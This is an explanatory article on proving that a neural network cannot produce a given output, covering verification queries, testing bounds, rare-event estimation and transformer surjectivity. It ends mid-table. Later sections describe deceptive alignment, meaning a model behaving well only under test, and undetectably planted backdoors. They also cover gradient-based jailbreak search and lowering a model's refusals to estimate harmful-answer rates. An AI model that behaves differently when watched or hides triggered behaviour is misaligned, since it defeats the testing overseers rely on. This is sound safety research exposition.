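# Proving that a neural network can never produce a given output, and using the result to find faults

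## What it means for an output to be unreachable

An unreachability check is a method for finding out whether any allowed input can make a trained neural network produce a given output. A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into another, such as a score for each kind of object the image might show. Training adjusts the network's many internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Ordinary testing runs the trained network on some inputs, while an unreachability check covers every input in a stated set, usually an infinite one. The check can end with an input that produces the output, a proof that no such input exists, or no answer.

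Checking whether a network can produce a given output is part of neural network verification, a branch of formal methods (the field of computer science concerned with proving properties of hardware and software). Most verification work tries to prove that something bad cannot happen, for example that slightly altering a photograph cannot change its label, or that a controller cannot steer a vehicle into an obstacle. The same check can also show that a network is unable to produce an output it should. If no image can make a classifier output "stop sign", the classifier is broken, but its average accuracy may barely reflect this when stop signs are rare in the test data.

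### A trained network as a function

After training, the network's weights are fixed, so the network is a fixed function f: ℝᵐ → ℝⁿ, which maps a vector of m real numbers to a vector of n real numbers. (If a system draws random numbers while it runs, we treat those numbers as part of the input.) To ask about reachability, we also need two sets. The *input set* I contains the allowed inputs, for instance all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The *output pattern* O contains the outputs in question, for instance all score vectors in which "stop sign" has the highest score.

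Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, call O reachable from I if f(x) is in O for some x in I. Such an x is a *witness*. If there is no witness, O is *unreachable* from I.

The *image* of I is the set of all outputs the network produces from inputs in I, f(I) = {f(x) : x ∈ I}. The *preimage* of O is the set of all inputs whose outputs lie in O, f⁻¹(O) = {x : f(x) ∈ O}. The output pattern O is unreachable exactly when the image contains no output in O, or equivalently, when no allowed input lies in the preimage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *PREMAP* that most verification methods work with the image. Unreachability is easier to think about in terms of the preimage, though, because the question is then whether one set, I ∩ f⁻¹(O), is empty.

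Preimages can be very large. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, consider the function −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ + 2. The inputs that give a value between 2 and 3 form an infinite band across the plane. They then compute the preimage of this band under a layer of ReLU units, which splits the calculation into four cases. One case requires x₁ to be positive and −0.46x₁ to be at least zero. No number satisfies both, so that piece of the preimage is empty. A proof that a whole network cannot reach an output can work the same way, by finding a contradiction in every piece.

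### Why an "invertibility check" does not run the network backwards

The question of whether a network can produce a given output is sometimes called invertibility, which can be confusing. A function is *injective* if it never gives two inputs the same output, *surjective* if it reaches every point of its output space, and *invertible* if it is both. Recovering the input from the output requires injectivity. Whether an output can occur at all concerns only surjectivity, which an unreachability check tests for a single output pattern.

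Ordinary networks are far from injective. In *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) altered an image of a handwritten 3 until it looked like a 6, and in another version like a 4. All three images gave exactly the same values on the 100 units of the network's first layer. Every later layer computes from those values, so the network's output was the same for all three. This doesn't prevent an unreachability check, because one witness is enough to show that an output is reachable, however many other inputs also produce it.

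Some techniques also work back from an output to a plausible input, mostly to explain what an image classifier has responded to. Forets and Schilling object that these are heuristics which pick one particular input and do not compute the actual inverse. If a heuristic finds an input that does produce the output, the output is reachable, but failing to find one does not prove that the output is unreachable.

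In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) state the general surjectivity question as "can any specified output be generated by some input?" If the answer is yes and the input set is the full input space, every output pattern is reachable. A negative answer shows that the network can't produce some output but doesn't identify which one. Jiang and Haghtalab also stress that surjectivity concerns only whether an input exists. Finding that input may take an infeasible amount of computation, so an output that is reachable in the mathematical sense may be unlikely to occur, or even beyond an attacker's ability to produce.

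### A network small enough to follow by hand

Nearly everything in the subject shows up already in a network with one input and two outputs. It uses the *ReLU*, the most common building block in this literature, a unit that outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). The input x lies in [−1, 1], and the network computes

- h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x)
- y = h₁ + h₂ and z = h₁ − h₂

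For x = 0.4, the hidden units are h₁ = 0.4 and h₂ = 0, so y = 0.4 and z = 0.4. For x = −0.4, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.4, so y is still 0.4 but z is −0.4. In general, y = |x| and z = x, so the image is the V-shaped curve y = |z|, with its point at the origin and its arms ending at y = 1.

The output y alone is not injective, since x and −x give the same y. The pair (y, z) is injective, because z hands back the input unchanged. Yet the pair is nowhere near surjective: it covers a thin curve and leaves out the rest of the plane. So perfect recovery of the input is compatible with missing almost every output. The reverse can happen as well. If the output space is the interval [0, 1], then y reaches all of it while confusing every x with its mirror image. (This also shows that "surjective" means little until somebody has said what the output space is.)

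The question is whether any input x in [−1, 1] produces the output pattern *y at least 0.9 and z between −0.5 and 0.5*. Each condition is easy to meet separately, since x = 0.95 gives a y above 0.9 and x = 0 puts z in the middle of its range. A sketch of the V makes the answer easy to guess, but nobody can sketch the image of a network with thousands of units. The exact argument comes later, with the methods that decide ReLU networks.

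A program that tries to prove or refute such a statement for all inputs in an input set is a *verifier*, and it needs the question in a form it can read. The common language for this is VNN-LIB. In the notation of its second version, which Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out, the query looks like this, apart from a line with the version number:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
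  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[0] 0.9))
(assert (>= Y[1] -0.5))
(assert (<= Y[1] 0.5))
```

X[0] is x, Y[0] is y and Y[1] is z. The first two assertions state the input set and the last three state the output pattern. The network is in a separate file, and the query constrains only the function the network computes. Roy and colleagues call a query satisfiable if some input makes all the assertions true and unsatisfiable otherwise, which correspond to reachable and unreachable. The type "real" lets the verifier treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, although a computer will run it with rounded ones.

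### Choosing the output pattern

Small changes in the wording of a query can reverse a verifier's answer. A single exact output vector is usually the worst choice of query. The example network has a one-dimensional input, so it can only trace a curve through its two-dimensional output space. The point (y, z) = (0.5, 0.3) is unreachable, and so is almost any other point, but this follows from the dimensions and is not evidence of a fault. The same is true of any ReLU network with fewer inputs than outputs. Even where the dimensions allow it, whether a score can equal exactly 0.73 rarely matters.

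A threshold is better, such as a steering angle beyond some limit or a risk score above 0.9. For a classifier, the natural pattern is that a given class wins. The classifier computes a *logit* for each class, a raw score that can be any real number, and class k wins if its logit is at least as high as each of the others. With ten classes, this gives nine linear inequalities, which most verifiers handle well. The choice between "at least as high" and "strictly higher" matters because a class that can tie for first place but never lead is reachable under the first wording but not the second.

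Patterns can also combine outputs in less obvious ways. In *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) consider a classifier with two ordinary classes and a third logit for abstaining on unfamiliar inputs. Their output pattern is "the larger of the two class logits is at least as high as the abstention logit". Its preimage is the set of all inputs for which the classifier picks a class instead of abstaining, and an engineer would hope that this set contains no unfamiliar inputs.

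Most classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns logits into positive probabilities that add up to 1, and whether an output is reachable can depend on whether the softmax counts as part of the network. Kotha and colleagues treat it as part of the training objective and leave it out of the network. Lomuscio and Maganti also dropped it when they tested their method on a classifier of Reuters news articles, to keep the problem simple. Leaving it out doesn't change which class wins, because softmax preserves the order of the scores, but a verifier that works on logits needs any condition on a probability rewritten in terms of logits. With two classes, for example, "probability at least 0.9" means that one logit exceeds the other by at least ln 9, or about 2.2. In exact arithmetic, no softmax classifier with two or more classes can output a probability of exactly 1, however good it is,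 although this can happen in rounded arithmetic.

Often the event that matters depends on more than the network's output. Kotha and colleagues give the example of a network that controls a moving object with an obstacle in its way. The network outputs only a control signal, and whether the object enters the obstacle at the next time step also depends on the current state and the equations of motion. The function f in the query therefore has to include the physics as well as the network. It also has to include any preparation of the input, such as cropping and rescaling a camera image. With language models, the network's output is even further from the output people ask about. One run of the network yields scores for the next token (a word or piece of a word), while people usually ask about a whole text, which a decoding program assembles over many runs. A proof about the network alone does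 not automatically apply to these larger systems.

### Choosing the input set

Whether an output is reachable depends just as much on the input set. For the example network, "y at least 1.5" is unreachable on [−1, 1], since y never exceeds 1 there. If all real inputs are allowed, the same network reaches it at x = 1.5.

Enlarging the input set can add witnesses but never remove them, so a proof of unreachability over one set also holds for every subset, and a witness in one set remains a witness in every larger set that contains it. A proof over a small set may not hold for a larger one, and a witness from a large set may lie outside a smaller one. If two sets only partly overlap, neither kind of result necessarily carries over from one to the other.

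Lomuscio and Maganti analysed a network that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. The network reads the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and it outputs a predicted reward for each push. They asked whether, with the cart close to the left end of its track, the predicted reward for pushing right could ever exceed that for pushing left by less than 10 units, or not exceed it at all. With the speed within ±0.2, the angle between −2 and −1.5 degrees and the angular velocity within ±0.25, no such state existed. When they widened the speed to ±0.4 and the angle to between −2 and 1 degrees, the solver found one: position −2.0, speed −0.4, angle −0.15, angular velocity 0.1. They call the second query a relaxation, but it also narrows the angular velocity to between 0 and 0.1. The two results are consistent because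 the state found lies outside the first query's range in both speed and angle.

The queries required x ≤ −2 but set no lower limit on position. Since the track ends at −2.4, the input set included carts far off the track. This did not weaken the unreachability result, which covered more states than necessary. The witness happened to lie on the track, but the solver could have returned a cart a hundred metres away. Lomuscio and Maganti describe the witness as a state in which the controller pushes the wrong way, but the query establishes only that the preference for the right was less than 10 units. Running the network once on the witness would show whether it actually prefers the left in that state.

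Position, speed and angle have physical ranges that are easy to write down, but images do not. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, DATE 2020) studies a network by Audi that reads a road image and computes the car's next waypoint and orientation. A sensible requirement is that the network should never suggest steering strongly to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. The output pattern takes only an inequality or two to express. But the input set contains all images in which the road bends strongly to the right, and the paper calls it "practically impossible" to express this as constraints on pixel values.

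Cheng and colleagues report that allowing every image with pixel values between 0 and 1 always produced counterexamples, and that experts rejected them because they looked unlike anything a camera would capture. Some had no texture at all. Such counterexamples are mathematically sound, but an engineer can learn almost nothing about driving from them.

Their solution was to learn the input set from examples. They trained a small second network to recognise a right-hand bend from the values in one of the driving network's late layers. Then they checked whether any values in that layer could make the small network detect a right-hand bend while the driving network steered left. To exclude absurd values, they allowed only the range seen on the training images, which came from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. They also proposed a monitor that raises a warning whenever the values leave that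 range while the car is on the road.

This set-up made it possible to prove that the network never outputs a suggestion to steer to the far left when the road bends right. The proof assumes that the monitor raises no warning and that the small network recognises every right-hand bend, since any bend it misses is left out of the proof unnoticed. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the adjacent lane, the small network did hardly better than chance, so the method could not be used. The workaround is ingenious, but it replaces the condition "the road bends right" with "a classifier classifies the road as bending right", and the value of the proof depends on how closely the two match.

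### Three verdicts and two uses

Cheng and colleagues also tried, and failed, to prove that the network never suggests steering straight ahead when the road bends right. They suspected a weakness in the network itself, but they had attempted the proof over the values in a late layer, and its failure did not supply an actual road image that produces this output. For real images, the verdict was therefore *unknown*. The other two possible verdicts are *reachable*, which comes with a witness, and *unreachable*, which comes with a proof.

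A verifier may return "unknown" because it runs out of time or memory, or because it uses an approximation of the network that is too coarse to decide the case. A long search that finds no witness does not guarantee that the output is unreachable. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports "unreachable" when a witness exists, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always returns either "reachable" or "unreachable". Soundness is essential, and a sound verifier is useful even if it often returns "unknown". A complete verifier may still return "unknown" if it reaches the user's time limit.

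In the field's annual competition, a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof that an output was unreachable, 10 for a correct counterexample, and nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A wrong answer lost 150 points. When tools disagreed, the burden of proof fell on the one that reported a counterexample, and the organisers ran the network on the input it had supplied to see whether the output occurred. This test takes little computation and is nearly conclusive, but there is no comparably simple way to confirm that an output is unreachable.

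Competition queries describe behavior the network should not have, so "unsatisfiable" is the desired result. This is the more familiar use of the check, to show that a forbidden output is unreachable. The verifier can run the same kind of query on an output the network is supposed to have, such as the "stop sign" class or the command to brake. In that case the desired result is a witness, meaning an input that produces the output, and a proof that the output is unreachable reveals a fault.

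Forbidden and required outputs call for different input sets. For a forbidden output, a large set is safer because a proof covers every realistic input in it, although the search may sometimes return an unrealistic input as a witness that the output is reachable. For a required output, a large set can make the network look better than it is. If the only image classified as "stop sign" is a patch of static, the class is reachable, but a car relying on the network will still drive past real stop signs. The input set should therefore be as realistic as possible, and someone should inspect the witness. If a required output is proved unreachable, however, a larger set makes the result more serious, because the proof rules out every ordinary input in the set as well as the strange ones.

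## What testing can and cannot show about an output that has not appeared

The easiest way to show that a network can produce an output is to run it until it does. Testing also avoids most of the work of writing a query. Cheng and colleagues had no way to express "the road bends right" as constraints on pixel values, but a tester only has to film some right-hand bends. Nor does the tester need a formula for the output pattern, as long as someone or something can recognise it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the example of "the model writes buggy code", which a tester could check by asking a second language model whether each program contains bugs. A test can also run the whole deployed system, including the camera, the rounded arithmetic and the program that assembles a text from tokens, while a proof covers only what the query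 describes.

Testing is often enough when an output is required. If a classifier labels one photograph of a stop sign correctly, the class is reachable. If it fails on a thousand of them, something is wrong, whether or not some other input could produce the class. Proofs have exposed faults that tests missed, as a later section describes, but hardly anyone would start with a proof. Testing is less conclusive for outputs that should never appear, because the best possible result is a long series of tests in which the output doesn't appear.

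### The rule of three

Suppose each test has the same unknown probability p of producing the output, and the tests are independent. The probability that n tests in a row all come out clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck, and statisticians usually rule out any p for which the run had less than a 5% chance of happening. The largest p that survives satisfies

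(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0.

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the output does not appear in n tests, the 95% upper bound on its probability is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*.

A million clean tests therefore still allow a probability of up to 3 in a million, which would mean up to 3,000 occurrences on average in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes about three billion clean tests, or five weeks at a thousand tests per second. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires about 50% more tests, because the 3 in these calculations becomes 4.6.

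The bound does not depend on the number of possible inputs, just as an opinion poll needs about as many respondents in a large country as in a small one. Sampling is therefore a good way to measure how often something happens. But it cannot show that an output is unreachable, because a single untested input could produce that output, and the number of untested inputs is usually enormous. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible prompts of exactly ten tokens. Three billion tests cover a fraction of about 3 × 10⁻³⁸ of them. If exactly one of these prompts triggers the output and the tester picks prompts uniformly at random, the tester would need 3 × 10⁴⁷ tests to bring the bound down to the true probability, which is more tests than there are prompts.

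### When the tests do not resemble the use

The derivation assumed that the tests are independent and that p is the same in testing and in use. Both conditions are hard to meet. A thousand consecutive frames of one video are closer to one test than to a thousand. People also rarely phrase a request exactly as the test set did, so p may be different in use.

Rewording a request can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without changing the meaning or trying to trick anyone, and estimated how likely several other models were to answer harmfully. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, their estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹². For the worst of the 25 rewordings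 it was 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times higher. The lower figure is far too small for them to confirm by counting, so the exact ratio means little. But the higher figure is large enough to detect with a few thousand repetitions, and a tester who tried only the original wording would have seen no sign of the risk.

The probability of an output under random testing is not relevant when someone chooses the inputs. An attacker looks for one prompt that works and can then reuse or publish it. If the model is deterministic, a trigger that random testing would hit once in 10²⁰ attempts will work every time for anyone who knows it.

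A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Wu and Hilton discuss *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that a model uses clues to distinguish training from real use and behaves well only in training. If such a model can also distinguish tests from real use, p is zero on everything that looks like a test, and even a billion clean tests put no bound on p elsewhere. Wu and Hilton present this as a particularly hard case and do not measure how often it occurs. They propose defining a distribution of inputs so broad that every input that could occur in use has some probability, however small, and estimating the probability of a catastrophic output over that distribution. The inputs that matter may be such a small share of the total that random sampling would almost certainly miss them.

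### Searching for the output on purpose

A tester can use *directed search* instead of drawing inputs at random. The tester defines a score that measures how close the output is to the pattern, then changes the input step by step to raise the score. The usual method is gradient ascent, in which each step moves the input a little in the direction that raises the score fastest. This direction is given by the gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes with each input number. Computing the gradient takes little computation and uses the same calculus as training a network.

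Text needs a variation, because tokens cannot change by small amounts. Wu and Hilton adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method other researchers had developed to find *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Their version picks a random position in the prompt and uses the gradient to predict how each possible replacement token would change the target's logit. It then draws a replacement at random, favouring tokens with a higher predicted logit, and decides at random whether to keep the change, with better odds for more promising prompts.

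A successful search ends in a witness, so many verifiers search before they attempt a proof. The small network from the previous section, with y = |x| and z = x for x in [−1, 1], shows why an unsuccessful search does not prove that an output is impossible. Suppose the output pattern is "y at least 0.9 and z at most −0.5", and the score is the smaller of the two margins, y − 0.9 and −0.5 − z. The pattern occurs when the score is at least zero. At x = 0.4 the margins are −0.5 and −0.9, so the score is −0.9. Decreasing x raises the score until x = 0.2, where both margins are −0.7. A small step either way then lowers the score, so the search stops there, even though x = −0.95 is a witness, with y = 0.95 and z = −0.95.

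The same search can be run on the pattern from the previous section, "y at least 0.9 and z between −0.5 and 0.5". Starting again from x = 0.4, it stops at x = 0.7 with a score of −0.2. The search ended closer to this pattern, which has no witness, than to the pattern that has one. For the reachable pattern, restarting from random points would soon find a witness, since every start to the left of zero leads to one. In a network with thousands of inputs, nobody knows how many restarts are enough.

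For some functions, finding an input that produces a given output is computationally infeasible. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed so that nobody can work back from it to an input. A failed search for a particular code therefore does not show that the code cannot occur. Its probability is still easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

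### Behaviour that someone has hidden

Trained networks are not hash functions, but whoever trains one can still hide weak spots from testing. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a malicious trainer can give any machine learning model a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that the trainer can trigger with specially prepared inputs. No efficient black-box test, meaning one that only runs the model and uses a feasible amount of computation, can distinguish the backdoored model from the original.

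The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning signatures that no feasible computation can forge without the secret key. This is a standard assumption in cryptography, and much of the internet's security depends on it. Because the theorem covers every efficient black-box test, using cleverer prompts or a hundred times as many would not help.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result for certain training methods that use random features. Again under cryptographic assumptions, the backdoor remains undetectable even to someone who has the network's weights and training data. A verifier reads the weights, so the stronger result is the one that limits it. A sound verifier would still never report the hidden output as unreachable, but it might well run out of time and return "unknown".

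Both results are about deliberate sabotage, and neither implies that ordinary training produces behaviour this hard to find. They matter most to someone who receives a network from a supplier they do not trust, because the network could pass every test they run and still have a hidden output that the supplier can produce at will.

### Estimating a probability too small to sample

An approach between sampling and proof is to estimate the probability of an output too rare to observe. Wu and Hilton's paper began this line of work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation. They fed random text to three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and tried to estimate how often a particular token would get the highest logit. They used eight kinds of text, including hexadecimal strings, jumbled Python code and Spanish words.

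To check their estimates, they first ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs of each kind. They then chose 256 tokens that had won between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually have produced no wins for a given token.

Their most accurate methods used *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the rare output common and then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the output appears only when a certain token fills three positions, and the token has a probability of 0.001 at each, so the output has a probability of 10⁻⁹. If the tester raises the token's probability to 0.5 at each position, the output appears in one sample out of eight. Each of those samples has a weight of (0.001/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹, so the average over all samples is 10⁻⁹,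 the original probability. In general, the tester averages p(x)/q(x) over the samples, where p is the original distribution and q is the altered one, and counts zero whenever the output does not appear.

To find a good altered distribution, the tester has to know roughly which inputs produce the output, so importance sampling has the same weakness as directed search. Wu and Hilton used gradients to look for these inputs. They also tried a method that needs no example of the output. It records the vector of numbers from which the model computes its logits, for many random inputs, and splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations from 65,536 vectors. The estimate is the fraction of combinations in which the target token has the highest logit. This method did worse than importance sampling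 but better than a baseline equivalent to plain sampling. Wu and Hilton were still interested in it because it could in principle work where search is hopeless, as with the hash function.

The comparison made the search-based methods look somewhat better than they were. Many of their raw estimates were zero, and Wu and Hilton adjusted all estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They repeated the test with a measure of error that can handle zeros, and confirmed that the search-based methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The brute-force runs had already shown that the model can produce these tokens, so an estimate of zero is not evidence that a token is unreachable.

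The recombining method, by contrast, tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. A combined vector may not correspond to any real input, so the method could give a positive probability to a token the model can never produce. Parulekar and Liu's own method uses the same internal vectors but approaches the output in stages, estimating at each stage the chance of getting one step closer (nine stages with a chance of one in ten each would give 10⁻⁹). Its estimates were less biased but varied more from token to token. They conclude that the best choice depends on which error is worse, and that the method that overestimates may be better for a cautious safety audit.

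### Replacing samples with an understanding of the network

ARC has since aimed to estimate a network's average behaviour from its structure, at least as accurately as random sampling could with the same computing time. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the possible gain with a detector that raises an alarm only when three conditions hold at once. If each condition has a probability of one in a million and they are independent, the alarm has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the alarm through random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million.

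Nearly all of that gain comes from knowing that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. ARC therefore plans to give the estimating program an explanation of the network's structure, written in a formal language and possibly as long as the network itself. It conjectures that a suitable explanation always exists, and calls this the *matching sampling principle*. ARC does not require the program to check the explanation. For the training-based version of the principle, it argues that accuracy on average over the randomness of training is enough. This may be reasonable for an estimate, but a proof requires an explanation that can be checked.

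The first substantial results are for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) take a network's weights and a bell-shaped distribution of inputs, and approximate how the distribution changes from layer to layer. They do this by tracking averages, variances, correlations and higher-order statistics, without running any inputs through the network.

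In one experiment, Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value inside a network 256 units wide would exceed a high threshold. Given the computing time for 5,695 samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. Their method had a relative error below 30% at probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, and it remained more accurate than the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller. But they have good guarantees only for random networks, and they name trained networks, the kind people would want to check before use, as a key challenge.

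### Rare answers and rare prompts

The ARC experiments draw inputs at random and treat the network as deterministic, but chatbots usually choose each token at random from the network's probabilities. The same prompt can therefore get a harmless answer a thousand times and then a harmful one. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random answers per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. The most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, went from 0.3% to 17.9%.

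Generating ten thousand answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal values to make it less likely to refuse, collected answers from this unsafe version, and weighted each by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, they could estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers. The method requires access to the weights. It also requires a second language model to judge which answers are harmful, and that model's mistakes carry over into the estimate.

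In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, extrapolate from tested prompts to the much larger number a model will receive in use. They define a prompt's *elicitation probability*, p, as the probability that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert the ten highest values in a test set to scores, −ln(−ln p). According to extreme value theory, for many distributions the highest score expected among n prompts grows roughly linearly with ln n, so they fit a line to the ten scores and extend it to larger n.

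One forecasting method was tested on prompts written to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used a sample of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability that any single prompt in a larger set of 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit the target behaviour. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests defined the behaviour as one fixed sentence, because its probability is quick to compute, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words.

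Jones and colleagues assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and they warn that attackers may adapt. Extrapolating along a straight line also works only if the worst prompts continue the trend seen in the less bad ones, and a backdoor that responds to one secret phrase may leave no trace in the ten highest scores. Jones and colleagues argue for forecasting over directed search because search can miss a behaviour by looking in the wrong place, or find one too rare to matter in practice. Rarity is a fair consideration for someone deciding whether to release a chatbot, but it has no bearing on whether the model can ever produce the output.

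*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes this field as "still in its infancy", and new methods keep appearing. For example, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes shifting sampling effort towards partly written answers that are informative.

Even a perfect estimate of an output's probability would not always settle whether the output is reachable. If x is uniformly random between −1 and 1, the example network produces "y at least 1" only when x = 1 or x = −1, so the output has probability zero even though it is reachable. If there are finitely many prompts and each has some chance of occurring, a probability of zero does mean that the output is unreachable. But an estimate always has some margin of error, and with 10⁴⁷ equally likely prompts, a margin of 10⁻⁴⁷ is too wide to rule out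 a single prompt that produces the output.

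## Whether the architecture already settles the question

Testing can leave open whether an output is possible, however long it runs. The network's design may already settle the question, so it is worth checking before using a solver. Some designs can reach every output, whatever the network learned in training. Others set a minimum value for an output or rule out certain combinations of outputs, and a few lines of arithmetic may be enough to prove it.

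Jiang and Haghtalab's paper on surjectivity is the main source for this step. They examine whether each common building block of modern networks can reach every point of its output space. If every block in a stack can, so can the whole stack, because the last block can produce the desired output from some vector, the block before it can produce that vector, and so on back to the input.

### What "almost always surjective" means

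A general claim about an architecture needs exceptions, because any layer can have bad weights. If they are all zero, for example, the layer gives the same output for every input. Jiang and Haghtalab allow for this with sets of *measure zero*, which take up no volume, like a line in a plane. They call a family of networks *almost always surjective* if, for all weight settings outside a set of measure zero, the network reaches every output outside a set of measure zero. This set of outputs can differ between networks.

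The exception for outputs doesn't affect most queries. The excluded set has zero volume, so it cannot contain the whole of a pattern such as "all scores above 0.9", which has positive volume. Only a query about an exact output vector could fall entirely within the excluded set.

The exception for weights is more of a concern. Randomly drawn weights would fall under it with probability zero, but training does not draw weights at random, and engineers sometimes compress a network by giving it *low-rank* matrices, which map space into fewer dimensions. Some researchers have argued that ordinary training also tends to produce low-rank matrices. Jiang and Haghtalab reply that trained matrices are usually close to low rank but not exactly low rank, so the outputs remain reachable but may need very large or unusual inputs. For example, if a layer shrinks one direction by a factor of 1,000, an output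 of 1 in that direction requires an input of 1,000.

### Why a normalised block reaches every output

Modern language models are mostly *transformers*, stacks of blocks that process a sequence of vectors. Each step inside a block normalises its input, passes the result through an inner function, and adds what comes out to the original input. The normalisation, usually *LayerNorm*, shifts and rescales a vector's entries to a standard average and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset. The path that carries the original input past the inner function is a *residual connection*. For one vector x, the step is

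g(x) = x + f(LN(x)),

where LN is the normalisation and f is the inner function. Engineers call this arrangement Pre-LayerNorm, because the normalisation comes before the inner function. Theorem 3.1 of Jiang and Haghtalab's paper states that g is surjective for every continuous f, with no exceptions at all.

The proof starts from the fact that normalisation keeps LN(x) within a fixed distance of the origin, however large x is. A continuous function is bounded on such a region, so the length of f(LN(x)) never exceeds some fixed number M. The inner function can therefore move the input by at most M.

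Now pick any target output y. An input x produces it if x + f(LN(x)) = y, or equivalently if

x = y − f(LN(x)).

If F(x) denotes the right-hand side, a solution is a *fixed point* of F, an x for which F(x) = x. Since f(LN(x)) has length at most M, F(x) has length at most ‖y‖ + M, where ‖y‖ is the length of y. So F maps the ball of radius R = ‖y‖ + M + 1 into itself.

By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous function from a ball to itself has a fixed point. In one dimension, the ball is the interval from −R to R. At the left end, the function's value is at least −R, so its graph starts on or above the diagonal line where output equals input. At the right end, the value is at most R, so the graph ends on or below the diagonal. Because the graph is continuous, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and F(x) = x at that point. The theorem is much harder to prove in higher dimensions,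 but it still guarantees that some x satisfies F(x) = x, and this x produces y.

The argument holds however training changes f, because the network still adds a bounded correction to its input. It also works for other continuous, bounded normalisations, and Jiang and Haghtalab extend it to whole sequences of vectors. A transformer block consists of two such steps in a row, so a stack of these blocks is surjective too.

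### The input that exists may not be allowed

A one-dimensional example shows how little this can mean for a practical query. LayerNorm is useless on a single number, since subtracting the average leaves zero, but the function tanh can take its place. It is continuous and stays between −1 and 1. Consider

g(x) = x − 5 tanh(x).

The correction never exceeds M = 5, so g reaches every real number. An input that gives the output 4 is a fixed point of F(x) = 4 + 5 tanh(x). Applying F repeatedly from x = 0 gives 4, then about 8.997, then almost exactly 9. The input is therefore very close to 9, where tanh is almost 1 and g(x) ≈ 9 − 5 = 4.

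But if the input set is [−1, 1], the output 4 is unreachable, because g falls steadily from g(−1) ≈ 2.81 to g(1) ≈ −2.81. It is still unreachable if the interval is widened to [−8, 8], because g never rises above about 3.03 to the left of zero and doesn't reach 4 to the right until x is almost 9.

Surjectivity over all real inputs does not establish which outputs a network can produce from a bounded input set, and most verification queries use a bounded set. A proof that the architecture rules out an output for all real inputs is more useful here, because it holds for any input set the user chooses.

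The bound M by itself also rules out some outputs. The inner function moves the input by at most M, so the network cannot produce an output more than M away from every allowed input. With M = 5 and inputs in [−1, 1], no output can exceed 6. This limit is loose. The true maximum is 2.81, but the limit would not have excluded the output 4.

### Which building blocks can miss outputs

Blocks without the residual connection have no such guarantee. The table gives the position for the main types when all real inputs are allowed.

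| Building block | Does it reach every output? |
|---|---|
| Pre-LayerNorm step with a continuous inner function | Yes, always |
| Linear attention | Almost always |
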